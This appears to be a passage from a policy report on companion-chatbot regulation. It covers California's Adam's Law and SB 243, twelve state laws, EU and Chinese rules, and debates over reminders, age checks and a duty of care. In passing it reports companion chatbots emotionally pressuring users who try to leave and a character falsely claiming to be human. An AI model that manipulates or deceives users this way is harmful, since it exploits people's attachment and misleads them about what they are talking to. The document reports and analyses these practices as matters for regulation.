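In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine a user's age, relying first on signals from the user's operating system or app store, or to give every user the protections meant for children. An operator can therefore no longer avoid duties by not knowing a user's age. From July 2027, the default settings for a child will switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and will limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

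The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing certain things with a child, including:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

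This is close to a legal definition of emotional manipulation, and it would cover many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when simulated users said goodbye. But it protects only children, and neither of these two laws prohibits a companion app in California from pressuring an adult to stay.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. The signed text is weaker, because it lets an operator respond to a credible and imminent threat by either notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connecting the child directly to a crisis helpline.

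In the first half of 2027, operators may also have no duty under SB 243 or Adam's Law to give minors the three-hour reminder. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, and most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no specified start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January.

Independent auditors must check operators' compliance by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A host the size of Chub would be far below that threshold. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of most of the safety duties.

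### Twelve state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by 1 September, shortly before Newsom signed Adam's Law. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, generally including measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

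| State | In effect | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Regular reminders for adults too; no extra protections for minors |
| California | January 2026 | Injured users can sue; stricter rules for children from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Operators must make reasonable efforts to estimate age; chatbots may not pose as doctors, dietitians or lawyers |
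| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimates only where the risk of sexual content justifies them |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, even without a lasting relationship |
| Oregon | 2027 | Clinical expertise must guide the response if a user remains suicidal after a referral |
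| Rhode Island | 2027 | No extra protections for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone |

Washington's rule comes closest to what Barry needed, but it also restricts fiction the most. The time traveller on Character.AI who answered "Yes, I am" would break it even if the user was playing along. A host could comply by having the character dodge the question, as Julia did, so the rule prevents only outright lies.

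### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act places its disclosure duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name, even for free. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design conversational systems so that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It does not require later reminders. The duty also covers open-source systems, many of which are exempt from the Act's other rules. Article 5 separately bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute probably does not cause enough harm to be banned.

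In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million under data protection law. It found that in February 2023 the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. Luka also had no way of checking users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. Neither failing depended on whether users knew that Replika was a program.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also barred companion services from obstructing people who wanted to leave, and required providers to give notice before withdrawing a feature. Replika's users had no such notice in February 2023. A final rule can differ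 from its draft, so these provisions are better evidence of the regulator's concerns than of companies' current obligations.

### One persona in three places

Suppose an adult in California talks to Wren on a large platform. The company that runs the platform is the operator under SB 243, so it must have a crisis protocol and must display a notice if a reasonable person could take Wren for a human. The builder who wrote Wren's description is not the operator, because the builder does not make the platform available. If the company uses another developer's model, that developer does not seem to become an operator just by supplying it.

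Adam's Law is more open to dispute because it defines the operator as a person who makes a companion *chatbot* available, without mentioning a platform. A parent's lawyer might argue that this includes a builder who publishes Wren, but the argument looks weak because Wren is a description, not an AI system, and a builder cannot check users' ages or limit their sessions. Both California laws leave other laws in place, so a builder may still face claims under those.

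If the builder opens a website where people can talk to Wren, the builder becomes the operator and takes on the same basic duties as the large company, because neither SB 243 nor New York's law exempts small operators. Noé Campo's Paris site, Seewa AI, would need to publish a crisis protocol if it had even one Californian user. Campo would also be a provider under the EU's AI Act. An American prosecutor, however, would have trouble penalising a site owner in France. SB 243 also would not stop Campo from reading an adult's messages or emailing them to say their companion misses them.

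Finally, somebody might download Wren's card and run it with an open-weight model on a home computer. That person isn't making a platform available to anybody else, so SB 243 imposes no duty on them. New York's definition of a user excludes operators, so its law doesn't require the person to give themselves a reminder. A site that only stores the card doesn't let anyone talk to Wren, and the model's developer may not know that Wren exists.

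It is harder to say whether the law covers the maker of the chat program. SB 243 defines a platform as one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", and a court might decide that a downloadable program does this. The maker could build a crisis notice into the software but could not see whether anyone needed it. If the user rents a model over the internet, the company providing it receives every message and could respond, but the text leaves unclear whether that company is an operator.

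Model developers face a clearer legal risk when they run chatbots themselves. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI trained and hosts ChatGPT, so the cases may do little to clarify the legal risk for a developer whose model someone else has downloaded.

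### Do reminders help?

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human, and that repeating the notice "interrupts that process" of growing attached. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

The evidence on attachment gives little support to the idea. Leira and the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to a program, though neither case tests the effect of interrupting a conversation with a reminder. A better test would randomly assign regular users of a companion to use it with or without reminders, then compare how attached they were after several months.

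The timing of the notices is also a problem. Minh Luong estimated that only the heaviest users of OpenCharacter spent as long as three hours a day there. If that is typical, a notice after three hours will reach very few people, and only those who chat without a long break. New York's notice at the start of a session reaches everybody, but it comes when the user is least absorbed in the conversation. A prompt to take a break might do some good for reasons unrelated to the chatbot being an AI.

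In a 2026 opinion article, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminders could also hurt isolated people, who may feel more alone when told that their one source of support is not human. This is also an argument rather than a trial result. It suggests not showing reminders while someone is confiding something painful, when a referral to a person would be more useful.

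The case for an initial notice is much stronger than the case for repeating it every three hours. An initial notice takes almost no effort to provide, and it would have spared Barry thirteen days of courtship. The legal requirement to repeat it is based on a guess about attachment.

### Age checks, bans and a duty of care

Rules for minors work only if the host can tell who is a minor. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users, partly because they force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose, of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, would instead let parents set a "child flag" on a device that apps and websites must respect. This would protect adults' privacy but would not help children whose parents never set the flag. California's use of signals from operating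 systems and app stores is a similar compromise. California's alternative, giving everyone the children's protections, avoids checks but treats adults as children.

Some legislators would rather keep minors away from risky companions. In 2025 Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, which would have barred companions for children if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or of sexual exchanges (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Connecticut has since adopted a similar test. This test is hard to meet because a language model can produce almost anything if users push it hard enough, so a cautious company may exclude everyone under 18. Ambrose objects that bans cut children off from the benefits. Bans may also send teenagers to smaller sites, which some went looking for after Character.AI set its own age limit.

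Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to create a duty of care, which would let companies choose their own safeguards but hold them responsible for foreseeable harm. It also calls for safety tests whose results companies must publish. The advocacy group's best point is that companies can drop voluntary measures whenever they like. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), forty attorneys general raised the same concern about Character.AI, warning that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors.

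Critics object that nobody knows in advance what such a duty demands. Ambrose criticises chatbot bills for "nebulous definitions" of harm. Trade associations told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, at its *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) hearing, that even the specific duties in an earlier draft of Adam's Law were too burdensome, and one group said they would cost startups disproportionately. A later draft required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to digests of the bill's versions published by CalMatters (2026). The signed law has no such general duty.

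A duty of care suits a large company well because the company can hire lawyers and researchers to work out what reasonable care means, and because the duty covers tactics that no legislator has thought of yet. The owner of a one-person site is more likely to follow a short list of rules that require the owner to disclose that the character is a program, show a crisis number, and keep the character from pleading with people to stay. The list will miss things, but the owner can read it in a minute and an investigator can check compliance almost as quickly.
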